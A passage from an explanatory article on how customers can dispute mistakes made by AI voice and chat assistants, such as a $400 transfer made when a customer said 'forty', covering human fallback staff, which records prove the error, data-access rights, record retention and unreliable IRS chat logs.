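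Even under the Spanish law, a customer could quickly reach someone who has no power to help. After Delta's agent cancelled a passenger's flight home, the passenger reached staff, but she says they refused to repair the booking. A company that wants its human fallback to work should let front-line staff reverse an agent's actions up to a certain value. If a call takes fifteen minutes and an agent's error costs the customer $30, arguing about who said what may well cost more than the refund.

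Staff also need enough time to deal with one customer at a time. TIGTA examined transcripts from 40 IRS employees who answered live chats and found that 24 had handled several chats at once, which increases the risk of sending one taxpayer's details to another. The auditors chose the sample from records that suggested overlapping chats, so it was not random.

### The evidence, and who holds it

To prove that she said "forty", the woman usually needs four different records: what she said, how the assistant interpreted it, the command the assistant sent and what the bank did.

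| Record | What it can prove | What it can't prove | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | She said "forty" | Which amount the assistant sent | The company that runs the assistant |
| Transcript | The software wrote down "400" | That she said it | The same company; she may see a copy in an app |
| Tool log | The assistant ordered a transfer of $400 | That she wanted it | The company, its software supplier, or both |
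| Receipt | The bank moved $400 | Who made the mistake | The bank; the customer, if it sends her one |

If the customer says 40 in the recording but the transcript shows 400, the speech recogniser made the mistake. If the transcript correctly shows 40 but the log shows 400, the language model made it. The customer usually has only the receipt, which proves the loss but not its cause. If she used an outside assistant, she may have to ask two companies for the other records, and each has an interest in finding the other at fault.

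In Britain and the EU, she can request a copy of her personal data, which the company must normally provide within a month. The copy should include a recording of her voice and will often include log entries about her account, though the company may withhold details that would expose its security checks. In the United States, she can start by requesting the documents that the bank relied on under Regulation E, but these may not include the recording if the bank never listened to it. Public bodies can be slow to respond. The National Taxpayer Advocate lists delays and inadequate responses to records requests among the ten most serious problems taxpayers had with the IRS.

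The records may also be deleted before she asks for them. If a company deletes recordings after 30 days, the one from 1 March will be gone by the time the woman's statement arrives, though she will still have almost two months to dispute the transfer. Keeping every call for years would create a privacy problem, especially where the device has picked up other people in the room. A better rule would be to keep recordings of calls that changed an account until the dispute period ends, and to stop deletion as soon as a customer complains.

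A log can also be wrong. The IRS's statistics showed one employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the system was supposed to allow only three, and contained 22,628 more codes for how chats had ended than there were chats. This was probably partly because employees had not closed chats properly. A taxpayer whose chat is wrongly coded "resolved" could have trouble convincing the next employee that the issue is still open. A company should check its logs against a sample of recordings before using them against a customer.

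The woman can strengthen her case on the day she notices the mistake. She should take a screenshot of the conversation before it expires, save the receipt, and write to both the bank and the assistant's supplier with the time of the request, the amount she asked for and the amount that left her account. In the same message, she should ask them to keep the recording and the log. If she no longer wants the assistant to make transfers, she should tell the bank.
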